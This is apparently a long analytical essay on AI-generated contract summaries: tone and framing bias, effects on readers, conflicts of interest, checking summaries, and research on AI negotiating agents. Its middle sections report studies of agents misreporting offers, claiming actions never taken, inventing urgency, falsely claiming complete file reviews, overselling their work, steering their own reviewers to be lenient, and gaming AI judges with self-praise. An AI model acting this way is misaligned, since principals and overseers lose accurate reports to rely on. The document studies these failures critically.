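In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI summaries change the tone of their source. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and three small open models to summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

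Many of these changes made the tone more neutral. The table totals the paper's figures for the product reviews. In it, "more positive" includes changes from negative to neutral, and "more negative" includes changes from positive to neutral.

| Model | Changed tone | More positive | More negative | Changed to fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
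| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | 3.8% |

For three of the models, changes in the two directions nearly balanced. Phi-3 mini mostly toned down praise. In the news interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative.

A neutral tone can mislead too, especially in a summary of a harsh contract. "The owner has access rights" calmly describes a clause that lets the owner enter the café at any hour without notice. It also omits the details that make the clause alarming. Changes in tone probably often come with omissions like this.

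GPT-4o-mini's labels are only roughly accurate. In a test on 500 reviews, they matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, at least one label would be wrong in about 15% of review-summary pairs (1 − 0.92²), which is about as often as three of the models appeared to change a review's tone. Mistakes within a pair are probably related, so labelling errors should have a smaller effect than this, but some of the measured changes are still unlikely to be real.

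In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet, lists its faults, then writes that they are disappointed and returning it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary also lists the faults and ends with the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* uses the same example to argue the opposite, that the summary softened the customer's disappointment.

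Adding two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, raised the average rate of tone changes to 26.42% in the final version of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). According to Alessa and colleagues' reply to reviewers, these models changed the tone of 27.8% and 26.5% of product reviews, respectively, and of more than 40% of interviews. The newer models were therefore no better on this test, though neither is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

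Asking the model to be neutral didn't help much either. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser and preserve the text's sentiment. Its rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. A stronger model may follow such an instruction better.

### Do readers act on the change?

After a reviewer complained that the researchers hadn't shown that AI summaries affected people's decisions, they added an experiment with 70 participants. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants chose to buy the product in about 84% of cases after reading the AI summary and 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading the summary.

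The purchase rate rose by 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 60%, though the paper's abstract describes people as "32% more likely" to buy.

Press accounts disagree about what the participants did. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that the researchers assigned people to read either original reviews or summaries. ScienceBlog reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of the same kind of product, and that the summary for one was more positive in tone than the review. In their reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues describe purchasing decisions based on either original reviews or altered summaries. This is closer to Live Science's account but doesn't rule out a choice between two products.

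If participants were choosing between two manufacturers, 52% is close to chance, and 84% is how often they chose a product over its rival after reading the summary. If they were judging one product at a time, the figures are how often they wanted it at all. A contract signer may face either kind of choice, depending on whether there is another offer.

Each participant must have made several decisions. The reported chi-squared value, which measures how far results depart from chance, is 78. With two equal groups, that would require about 660 decisions, or nine or ten per person. The test treats these decisions as independent, but one person's choices usually resemble each other. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the chi-squared value suggests, though a difference of 32 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

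The experiment used only summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive, which happened to about 4% of product reviews in the first version's figures. If each such summary raises purchases by 32 points and no other summary has any effect, AI summaries would raise purchases by slightly more than one point overall. A café whose own contract received one of the altered summaries could still be affected much more than that average suggests.

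These summaries were also unfaithful to their sources. ScienceBlog describes a headlamp summary that dropped the customer's complaints about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port. Readers who then wanted the headlamp did so partly because they hadn't seen those complaints. The researchers compared altered summaries with full reviews, so their result can't separate the effect of tone from the appeal of a short, clear text. A third group, given summaries that kept the original tone, would help separate the two.

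The study is therefore good evidence that people act on AI summaries that make something sound better than the source does, but weaker evidence about framing in the strict sense, where the summary keeps every material fact.

### What the reader sees first

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the effect of a summary's position on the page. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms.

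Participants who read a summary moved towards its position, compared with those who saw no summary. The difference in attitudes was about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether the summary was about benefits or harms. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who read about benefits was more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, though by slightly less, while summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either.

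Moving the summary from the middle to the top slightly increased its effect on attitudes. The increase was clear for summaries about harms (0.17 standard deviations) but not for those about benefits. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Because signing is an action, intentions are probably a better guide to it than attitudes, so there is little reason to expect position alone to have a large effect on signing.

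The experiment's main effect comes from comparing a summary of a product's benefits with a summary of its harms. These contain different facts and arguments, and a reader couldn't reconstruct one from the other, so the effect isn't framing as defined here. Only the comparison of positions kept the content the same, but it moved the whole summary around a page of other results, which is different from changing the order of terms within a contract summary. A tenant might still react strongly to a notice period in the first line and barely notice it in the last.

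Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who generally trusted AI and on those who knew less about the topic. Something similar could happen with contracts, where a first-time tenant knows less than an experienced one about what a normal lease contains. People who choose to use an AI negotiating agent probably also trust AI more than average.

AI can also make people less susceptible to the way a choice is presented. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults in the UK and the US for four common biases, including anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first number they see. Participants received either no AI help, help they had to click for, automatic advice, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce bias, but how much depended on its design and on the bias. The experiment didn't test gain and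 loss wording, so it doesn't show whether an assistant that prompted the tenant to reconsider "You would lose £600" would change the answer.

### Trust in plain language

Plain wording can affect what readers think of the company as well as the terms. Tim Samples and Tari Dagogo-Jack, of the University of Georgia, ran five studies of online terms of use, some with plain-language summaries and some without. They asked participants how well they understood the terms, how much they trusted the company and how comfortable they would be sharing personal information with it.

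*Do you trust me now?*, the Terry College of Business's account of the research, reports that people trusted companies more and were more willing to share their information when the companies provided summaries, because they understood the terms better. But a clear summary could also reduce trust by helping readers notice terms they disliked. Dagogo-Jack gives the example of a company that takes users' data, uses it however it wants and leaves them no legal recourse.

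This study is the closest of these to contract summaries, since participants read the kinds of terms found in real contracts and reported whether they would give up data under them. The account doesn't include effect sizes. Willingness to share data is also a weaker commitment than signing a three-year lease, and the summaries were presented on behalf of the company whose terms they described. A tenant who gets a clear summary from an AI agent might think better of the agent but not of the landlord.

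Trust based on understanding is mostly good, but readers may feel they understand more than they do. Most of the parents quizzed on a privacy policy failed at first, even those shown the most successful design. A reader can find every sentence easy to read and still not know what happens when two of them apply together.

Plain language is most dangerous when a summary omits harsh terms. A complete, readable summary earns the company some goodwill but also exposes those terms, which may drive customers away. Leaving them out earns the goodwill without that risk. Samples and Dagogo-Jack warn of a related practice, "privacy washing", in which companies use friendly language and summaries to seem more trustworthy than they are. A model could produce the same effect by accident if it drops a long, awkward clause to keep the summary readable. A sender who wants the faster signing that Docusign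 promises its customers would have little reason to look for the omission.

### How much of this applies to contracts?

None of these experiments gave people an AI summary of a contract, varied the framing, and recorded who signed. So any conclusion about contracts has to combine studies that each tested only part of the situation.

| Evidence | Same facts in each version? | AI summary? | Contract terms? | What participants decided |
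|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korobkin and Guthrie | No | No | Settlement offer | Whether to accept, hypothetically |
| Gilliland and Dunn | Yes | No | Settlement offer | Whether to accept, hypothetically |
| Alessa and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Whether to buy and at what price |
| Xu and colleagues, position | Yes | Yes | No | Attitudes, intentions and policy support |
| Terry College of Business | Yes, but some saw an added summary | Not specified | Terms of use | Trust and willingness to share data |

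Gilliland and Dunn provide the best evidence that wording alone can change whether people accept a legal offer, but their experiments were almost ideal for finding such an effect. The settlement and the trial had the same average value, so neither was obviously better. The participants were students who had nothing of their own at stake and knew only a few facts about each dispute. A tenant choosing between similar flats at £1,200 and £1,500 has a reason to prefer the cheaper one, and a change of verb is unlikely to outweigh it.

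Other features of contracts could make framing more powerful. A lease summary may describe fifteen terms and slant them all in the same direction, while a settlement offer has one main number. The tenant may also see only the summary, whereas the students could see all the facts of their small dispute. Nobody has shown whether small slants add up across a long summary or whether readers start to discount them, as many people do with advertising.

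Framing probably changes some decisions about contracts, mainly close ones. The gap of 14 to 28 points is too large an estimate for ordinary leases, where many people decide they want the flat before they read anything. It may be more realistic for a settlement or a renewal, where the choice is between a certain outcome and an uncertain one.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could offer people several weeks of paid online work under a real contract, with deductions for missed sessions and a fee for leaving early. Participants could also choose another job with known pay. For half of them, the contract would be the better choice, and for the other half it would be worse. Everyone could open the full contract with one click, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five groups:

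- the contract without a summary
- a complete summary in neutral wording
- a complete summary that makes the terms sound attractive
- a complete summary that makes them sound unattractive
- the attractive summary with the leaving fee removed

Before the experiment, lawyers would check that the three complete summaries conveyed the same terms. A separate group of readers, given plenty of time, should also be able to answer the same questions from any of the three. The researchers would then record who accepted, who opened the contract and who could say how much leaving early would cost.

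The most important result would be how many people accepted the worse contract, because an attractive summary does no harm when it persuades people to take a good job. An unattractive summary could harm them by putting them off that job. Comparing the last group with the group that saw the complete attractive summary would also show whether omission or framing causes more bad decisions.

A five-group study would need about 390 people per group, or 1,950 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%. Xu and colleagues recruited slightly more than that. Detecting an effect as large as the one in Gilliland and Dunn's first experiment would require only about 45 people per group.

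### The contract is framed too

A defender of AI summaries could point out that the contract wasn't neutral either, because its drafter also chose what to put first and what to call things. The café's contract might have a section headed "Flexible Cancellation" that calls the £400 fee an "Early Completion Adjustment". A summary that calls it a cancellation fee is less slanted than the original. Every version of the contract also has some framing, because it has to put something first. On this view, it is fair to compare the summary's slant with the drafter's.

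This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfectly neutral summary, but if few signers read the contract, the drafter's framing reaches few of them, while the summary's framing reaches nearly everyone who relies on it. A signer who does open the contract can at least find the exact words that a court would interpret.

The two slants can also combine, because a model's summary sometimes keeps the emphasis of the document's opening. Alessa and colleagues split each source into three equal parts and measured how closely the summary resembled each one in meaning. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. For Gemma 3 27B, the rate on product reviews was 23.7%. One reviewer objected that the threshold for "noticeably" was arbitrary. Openings also often introduce a document's subject, so a good summary might resemble them. Still, a drafter who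 puts the attractive terms on page one may get a more attractive summary.

Whoever controls the summariser's instructions can do more to limit framing than the reader can. A sensible rule is to keep each qualifier in the same sentence as the term it narrows, so that "You can cancel at any time" never appears without the £400. Another is to state both the amount kept and the amount lost, which for the disputed deposit would be "You would get back £600 of your £1,200 and lose the other £600." The tenant would then see together the two descriptions that the Adelaide students saw separately, although those experiments didn't test whether this removes the effect.

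## Who produces the summary and whose interests it serves

A café owner who wants a summary of a machine-hire contract can paste the contract into a chatbot, click a summary button on the signing screen, or read an overview sent by the machine's owner. If an AI agent negotiated the contract, the agent will supply its own account. Any of these summaries could be faithful, but each requires someone to decide which terms are material, and the four sources gain different things if the café accepts the contract.

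| Source of the summary | Who chooses what is material | What the source gains if the reader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own assistant | The assistant, following its developer's defaults and the reader's questions | Usually nothing beyond a satisfied user |
| A signing platform that the sender pays for | The platform's software, though the sender may decide whether the reader sees the result | A higher completion rate to advertise to senders |
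| The other side | The other side | The contract |
| The AI negotiating agent | The agent, following its principal's instructions | A task that looks successful and, for the company running it, perhaps a fee |

The developer of the reader's own assistant has the least reason to favour a signature, because it earns the same subscription fee whether or not the reader signs. Advertising complicates this slightly. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI was testing ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users of its Free and Go plans, while Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of ads. If an ad for a rival machine appeared below the summary, OpenAI would have a small stake in the café's decision. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which users trusted an AI's neutrality less when it disclosed advertising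 for a product they had asked about. The experiment doesn't show that ads change what a summary contains.

Signing platforms such as Docusign have a clearer interest, because their paying customers are the senders. The sender may also control who sees the summary. According to Adobe's user guide, the sender can read the summary after sending the agreement and hide it from recipients until the first of them has finished. According to its administrator guide, the sender generates and reviews the summary first, then chooses whether to share it. In both versions, a sender who dislikes a prominent line about the three-year renewal can withhold the summary.

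If senders can hide summaries, they could bias what recipients see even when the software is neutral. Suppose 100 contracts contain a renewal clause and the software mentions it in 60 of the summaries. If senders hide half of those 60 and none of the others, recipients see 70 summaries, of which only 30 (43%) mention the clause. These numbers are invented, and many senders probably never look at the summary. Platforms have a reason to be accurate, because senders don't want customers who later dispute what they signed.

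The counterparty has the strongest interest in getting the reader to sign, and it has complete control over its own summary. EU prospectus summaries are written by the counterparty, which is probably one reason why EU law prescribes so much of their content. The reader at least knows who wrote such a summary and can be more skeptical of it. The counterparty can also influence summaries it doesn't write. Arbel (2022) warned that a drafter can write a contract with the reader's AI tool in mind.

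### An agent's report on its own work

An agent that has negotiated a lease is the best informed of the four sources. For example, the landlord may have offered a right to leave after six months, which the agent gave up in exchange for a lower deposit. Neither the offer nor the trade appears in the final lease, so an assistant that reads only the lease can't report them. But if the trade was poor, a full report would reveal the agent's mistake.

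The most direct evidence on such reports comes from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. The seven games ranged from selling a bicycle to setting an engineer's hourly rate and contract length. In one condition, a simulated user privately told its agent what it wanted, answered the agent's questions and had to consent to the final deal. The user never saw the messages between the two agents, so it had to rely on its agent's account, as the tenant does.

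Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked both conversations for misreporting, which meant telling the user something inconsistent with the negotiation or leaving out an important alternative. Agents did this in about 13% of games. In one, the agent reported an offer of $52 when it was $48. In another, the agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Agents also claimed in 3.3% of games to have taken actions they hadn't, and invented a reason to hurry in 2.5%.

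Misreporting rates varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, misreported in 46% of games, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.3%. The users were simulated and an AI judge identified the misreports, so these rates are approximate. The games also had far fewer terms than a lease.

Results were similar in Liu's bargaining test of openly available models. In 0% to 27% of negotiations, depending on the model, agents sought approval for an amount the other side hadn't offered. The rate was at most 7% for every model except one outlier, gpt-oss-20b. Some of these requests were for approval of a counteroffer, so the share of false reports must be lower.

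Results from other kinds of work are much worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a software team's plans or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was short enough for the models to read in full. The study compared each report with a log of what the model had opened, and counted a file as read if the model had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

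By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, with agents falsely claiming a full review in 52.8% and not disclosing the gap in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

Four models took part in both studies, and their results are very different in the two tasks.

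| Model | Misreported to its user in a negotiation | Left files unread in a review | Gave a misleading report when files were unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9% | 78% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6% | 67% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1% | 75% | 83% |

The two GPT models were the most accurate of the four about offers and the least accurate about how much they had read. An offer is usually one figure in a recent message. To describe a review accurately, the agent has to keep track of what it hasn't done and say so without being asked. A report on a lease includes both the offer and an account of the review. The tenant can probably trust "The rent is £1,200" more than "I've checked the rest of the lease and found nothing unusual", especially if the bargaining concerned only five of the lease's clauses.

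In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared records of agents' work with 435 reports the agents had given to real software developers. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

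In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database error, but its new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The developer discovered the problem after restarting the server and seeing the same error. An agent negotiating a lease could make the same kind of mistake by reporting that the landlord had dropped the cleaning fee, when the landlord had agreed to this in a message but the fee was still on page 19 of the lease. The tenant might not discover the fee until moving out.

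Reports can also drift towards what the agent intended to do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), another study outside negotiation, compared agents' plans and final reports with records of their actions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out isn't a fault in itself, because nobody wants to read about every message in a negotiation. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report drifted back towards the plan. For example, an agent that sought a six-month break clause but settled for twelve months might describe the result as closer to its original aim than it was.

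*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified complaints about agents and found that 10.3% concerned agents that misstated what they had done. This is a share of complaints, not of tasks, and it includes only misstatements that someone noticed.

### Pleasing the user and looking successful

One possible explanation is that models tell users what they want to hear. Pan and colleagues cite research in which AI assistants tended to agree with users' beliefs rather than tell the truth, and agreed more when they could see earlier conversations with the same user. This would affect the reader's own assistant as well as a negotiating agent. A café owner who writes "I've found the perfect machine, is the contract OK?" may get a more favourable summary than one who asks what is wrong with the contract.

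But agents in the negotiation games also misled users who had expressed no opinion. In one version, the user answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents still misreported, claimed actions they hadn't taken or invented urgency in 8.6% of these games, compared with 14.3% when the user participated fully. In one game, the agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". Misreporting had almost no correlation with the user's payout (0.03), so it didn't get users better deals either.

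Training is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues point out that evaluators who accept a claim of success without checking the records reward the report instead of the work. They cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate. A negotiating agent trained on whether users approve its deals would have a similar incentive to leave out bad concessions, because users are less likely to approve a deal when the report mentions one.

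*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking". It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work and downplayed problems, though its author hadn't seen them tell clear, obviously intentional lies. When asked directly whether they had completed all their instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't. The essay describes one person's experience, mostly on very difficult tasks, and newer versions have replaced both models. Still, it suggests that an agent's report can omit something the agent would disclose if asked.

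The essay also gives some reason to think that models are lenient toward their own work. When models launched other AIs to review it, they sometimes gave instructions that produced milder reviews, and their write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers that unfinished work was finished. Yang and colleagues mention another assistant that learned to append evaluations calling its own answers helpful or perfect. These examples show leniency and self-praise, but they don't measure how strongly a model prefers its own output. A test of that for contracts would ask a model to rank its own deals against other agents' deals without telling it which were its own. Still, the examples suggest that a second summary is more useful if the negotiating agent doesn't commission it.

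### Would a well-intentioned agent be enough?

Suppose developers solved all of this and built an agent that sincerely tried to do what the tenant wanted. It would have no reason to hide a bad concession or push for a signature. The tenant would have little to gain from opening the lease before approving the agent's half-page report if the agent also knew what the tenant would find material, conveyed it without error, and served wishes that the tenant had settled before reading.

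Sincerity towards the principal, the person an agent acts for, requires more than ordinary good behaviour. *Loyal Agents* (2026) observes that developers mostly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which doesn't specify how an agent should protect its principal against someone with opposing interests. In a simulated rental negotiation, GPT-5.5, acting for the tenant, disclosed the tenant's budget and lease constraints to the landlord. The disclosure may have been honest and even helpful to the landlord, but it would weaken the tenant's position. Even if we assume that the agent is loyal as well as honest, the argument's premises still need to be defended.

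The premise about knowledge is plausible. A personal assistant with access to the tenant's email and calendar could find evidence of a job application in another city, a dog and a habit of paying late. Few tenants would tell a lawyer all this, and fewer would connect it to the right clauses. Even a little information can help an agent match a person's tastes. In Project Deal, Anthropic's agents had only the information from interviews of less than ten minutes, yet one bought its owner the exact model of snowboard he already had.

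That purchase also shows the problem with the premise, because the agent had judged the man's taste perfectly but lacked the one fact that made the snowboard useless to him. Similarly, a tenant who is privately thinking about leaving a partner has a strong interest in the rules on ending the lease early, but may not have written about it anywhere. A sincere agent could ask, but it would need a reason to raise the subject. Asking "Might you need to leave early?" is easy, but a thirty-page lease could prompt fifty such questions, and the tenant delegated the negotiation to avoid them.

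A defender of the second premise can cite GPT-5.6 Terra's 1.3%. Models are improving quickly, a sincere agent would check its own report, and a tired tenant reading thirty pages would surely make mistakes too. The Redwood essay estimated a roughly 70% chance that the behaviour it described would be greatly reduced within a year. These points support the claim that a good agent's report may soon be more reliable than the tenant's own reading, if it isn't already.

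"Without error" is a much stronger claim. If misreports were independent, an agent that misreported 1.3% of deals would have about a 73% chance of misreporting at least one in 100 (1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰), and those deals would be far simpler than leases. A well-intentioned agent can also be deceived. In financial-advice scenarios in *Loyal Agents*, GPT-5.5 changed its recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency, although it had access to information about the users' need for ready cash. Similarly, a loyal agent might tell the tenant that another applicant is about to take the flat because it accepted a false claim from the landlord's software. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from the agents working under it without verifying them.

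The third premise fits simple deals best. Someone selling a bicycle can decide on a minimum of $60 and have no other preferences about the sale. Liu's simulated principals worked this way. Tenants also settle some things in advance, such as the highest rent they can pay and the date they need to move.

But even simple limits can change during a negotiation. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightened its limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that agents reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. A sincere agent should do better, since the principal had stated the change. It would have more trouble with preferences that were never firm. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented their user's flexible preferences to the other side as fixed demands in 17% of games, compared with 3% when the agent had only written instructions. One user described a price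 as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable".

People form many of their wishes about a contract only when they read its terms. A tenant may have no view on whether the landlord can show the flat to buyers at weekends, then read the clause and find that it matters a great deal. If the report leaves the clause out because the tenant never mentioned it, the tenant has no chance to form the wish that would have made it material. This objection applies even to an agent that knows all the tenant's present wishes and reports them perfectly.

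The agent could instead predict what the tenant would want after reading the lease carefully. That is probably the best reply, and for most clauses the prediction would be easy. It is harder when the tenant's reaction depends on how the agent describes the term, as the experiments on framing suggest it sometimes does. A tenant who would accept a deposit settlement described as a gain but refuse the same one described as a loss may have no settled preference for the agent to predict. The agent still has to choose a description, and that choice partly determines the tenant's answer.

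## Checking a summary against the contract

A bad summary does little harm if someone compares it with the contract before the reader approves the contract. The reader could do this, or software could, including a second AI model. To test support, the checker looks for a clause behind each statement, so a summary with twelve statements requires finding twelve passages. Testing coverage, meaning whether the summary leaves out anything important, takes more work. The checker has to read the whole contract, perhaps thirty pages, and know what matters to this reader, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save.

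### Do readers notice errors?

No published experiment seems to have put errors into AI contract summaries and counted how many readers found them. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) tested people who had already seen the original material, so they were better placed to notice errors than most people signing a contract. Participants watched an animated clip of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. A day or two later, they read a summary of the clip and took a recognition test. Some summaries gave the wrong road sign, either a yield sign instead of a stop sign or the reverse.

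According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a blog post about the research, participants who read an accurate summary picked the right sign 83.6% of the time. Those who read a misleading one picked it 44.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

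The gap of 39 points probably combines help from the accurate summary, which presumably reminded people of the right sign, with harm from the misleading one. SmarterArticles explains that the researchers planted the error by editing AI-written summaries to swap the details. 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, incorrectly describes the misleading summaries as the AI models' own mistakes.

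The models made many mistakes on their own. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 factual summaries of the clip and a nearly identical one, and 19 didn't mention that the car hit anyone. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice the omission. Someone who had watched the clip surely would, but someone who read only the summary would see at least 300 words about traffic and have no reason to suspect a collision. Two short videos and one prompt can't provide an error rate for contracts, and models may well handle a written lease better than a video.

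The memory result matters most for a tenant who does read the lease. If the lease says that a claim needs ten days' notice and the tenant later reads "ten working days" in a summary, then on this evidence the tenant may well remember the summary's version and believe it came from the lease. Unlike the participants, who couldn't replay the clip, the tenant can open the lease again, but that only helps if the tenant compares the two texts side by side rather than from memory.

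Warnings may not help much. 商傳媒 reports that the distortion was just as large when participants knew that AI had written the summary, and that their trust in AI made no difference. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown with user reviews, participants ranked the summaries below the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. A warning like Adobe's might therefore make signers more sceptical without changing what they take from the summary.

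A wrong summary may also make it harder for readers to remember accurate information. Deccan Herald describes earlier work at MIT in which people who received misleading AI summaries or chats retained less of the true information from their reading and felt less confident about what they remembered.

### Does reading the original help?

The obvious way to check a summary is to read the contract itself. In *Read but Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading helps with one common contract, American homeowners' insurance. They gave 2,440 homeowners descriptions of losses and asked whether a typical policy would cover each one. A control group answered from general knowledge, while the others saw the relevant excerpt from the country's most common standard policy beside each question.

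The excerpts totaled 756 words, so nobody had to search a long document for the right clause. Across seven scenarios, seeing the policy text raised accuracy in three by about 13 to 34 percentage points, lowered it in three by about 18 to 33 points, and made no real difference in one. Among people who saw the text, the share answering correctly ranged from roughly 20% to 72%.

Reading the contract text can make people less accurate. The earthquake excerpt excludes losses caused by an earthquake, then restores cover for fire that results from one. When the scenario was a fire started by an earthquake, people who saw this text were 25 points less accurate than people who saw nothing. Schwarcz and colleagues cautiously suggest that many readers stopped once they thought they had the answer. Another excerpt, which lowered accuracy by 32 points, excludes losses from "neglect" but defines neglect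 as failing to protect property at or after the time of the loss. The homeowner in that scenario had seen a switch produce sparks before the fire and simply stopped using it, so the definition doesn't apply.

The researchers, two of whom are law professors who specialise in insurance, made the same mistake. They first classified the collapse of a termite-damaged deck as covered because the policy includes hidden insect damage. They changed their classification after OpenAI's o3, an AI model they were using to confirm their answers, identified a later provision that ruled the claim out.

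Some of the control group's accuracy was probably luck. A homeowner who assumes that insurance pays for fires gets the earthquake fire question right without knowing about the exclusion. Insurance policies also contain more exceptions to exclusions than most contracts do, and Schwarcz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to every consumer contract. But in a 1970 study they cite, only about half of tenants could answer simple questions about specific lease terms, although about 70% found most of their lease terms fairly easy to understand.

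People who saw the policy text were also more confident in their answers, including in scenarios where the text had made them less accurate. Reading the contract, like reading a summary, can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate.

This makes reading the original a less reliable remedy for a bad summary than it seems. A reader who misunderstands the clause can't reliably tell whether the summary matches it, and may even reject a correct one. A summary saying "The policy doesn't pay for earthquake damage, but it does pay if an earthquake starts a fire" would probably serve many homeowners better than the excerpt did, though this is a guess because the experiment didn't include summaries.

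### Can software tell "must" from "may"?

Software doesn't get tired or stop halfway through a provision. The simplest automatic check gives a score for how similar a summary is to its source. Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, tested whether such scores respond to changes in legal meaning. The test has four steps:

1. Take a sentence from one of two Quebec statutes, written in French, on car insurance and road safety.
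2. Make one small edit that changes its legal effect, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), swapping the insurer and the insured, turning "before" into "after", deleting "not" or multiplying an amount by ten.
3. Ask the checker to score the original sentence against itself, against the edited version and against an unrelated sentence.
4. Calculate how much of the checker's range the edit used up.

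The result is 373 pairs of sentences. On average, the words shared by the two sentences in a pair make up 93% of all the distinct words in either. The last step uses a formula that Baral calls the margin:

margin = (identical score − edited score) ÷ (identical score − unrelated score)

A checker that treats the edited sentence like an unrelated one gets a margin of 1. A checker that barely notices the edit gets a margin near 0. One version of BERTScore, a popular measure that compares words through a language model's numerical representation of them, gave average scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.193. Its margin is therefore

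(1.000 − 0.982) ÷ (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 ÷ 0.807 ≈ 0.022

| Checker | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| AI judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (highest of seven similarity measures) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 (lowest of the seven) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
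| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The seven similarity measures always scored the edited sentence below the identical one, but a pass mark strict enough to catch a change from "must" to "may" would probably also reject most good summaries. A summary has to reword its source, and an accurate rewording would probably lower the score more than that change does.

Two-way entailment did much better. A model trained for the purpose estimates whether the original entails the new version and whether the new version entails the original. The method uses the lower of the two scores. These are the support and coverage tests, respectively, applied to a single sentence.

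Checking whether the contract supports each statement in a summary doesn't catch omissions. Checking the reverse, whether everything in the contract follows from the summary, would fail every summary, because half a page can't cover everything in a thirty-page lease. The reverse check can work if it is run one clause at a time, but someone first has to decide which clauses the summary should include.

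The entailment checker also made mistakes on easy cases. Its average score for a sentence paired with itself was only 0.784, and on about 7% of the pairs it failed to score the identical sentence above the edited one. Baral points out that a common quality test, which requires a near-perfect score for identical sentences, would have ruled out this checker even though it responded best to legal meaning.

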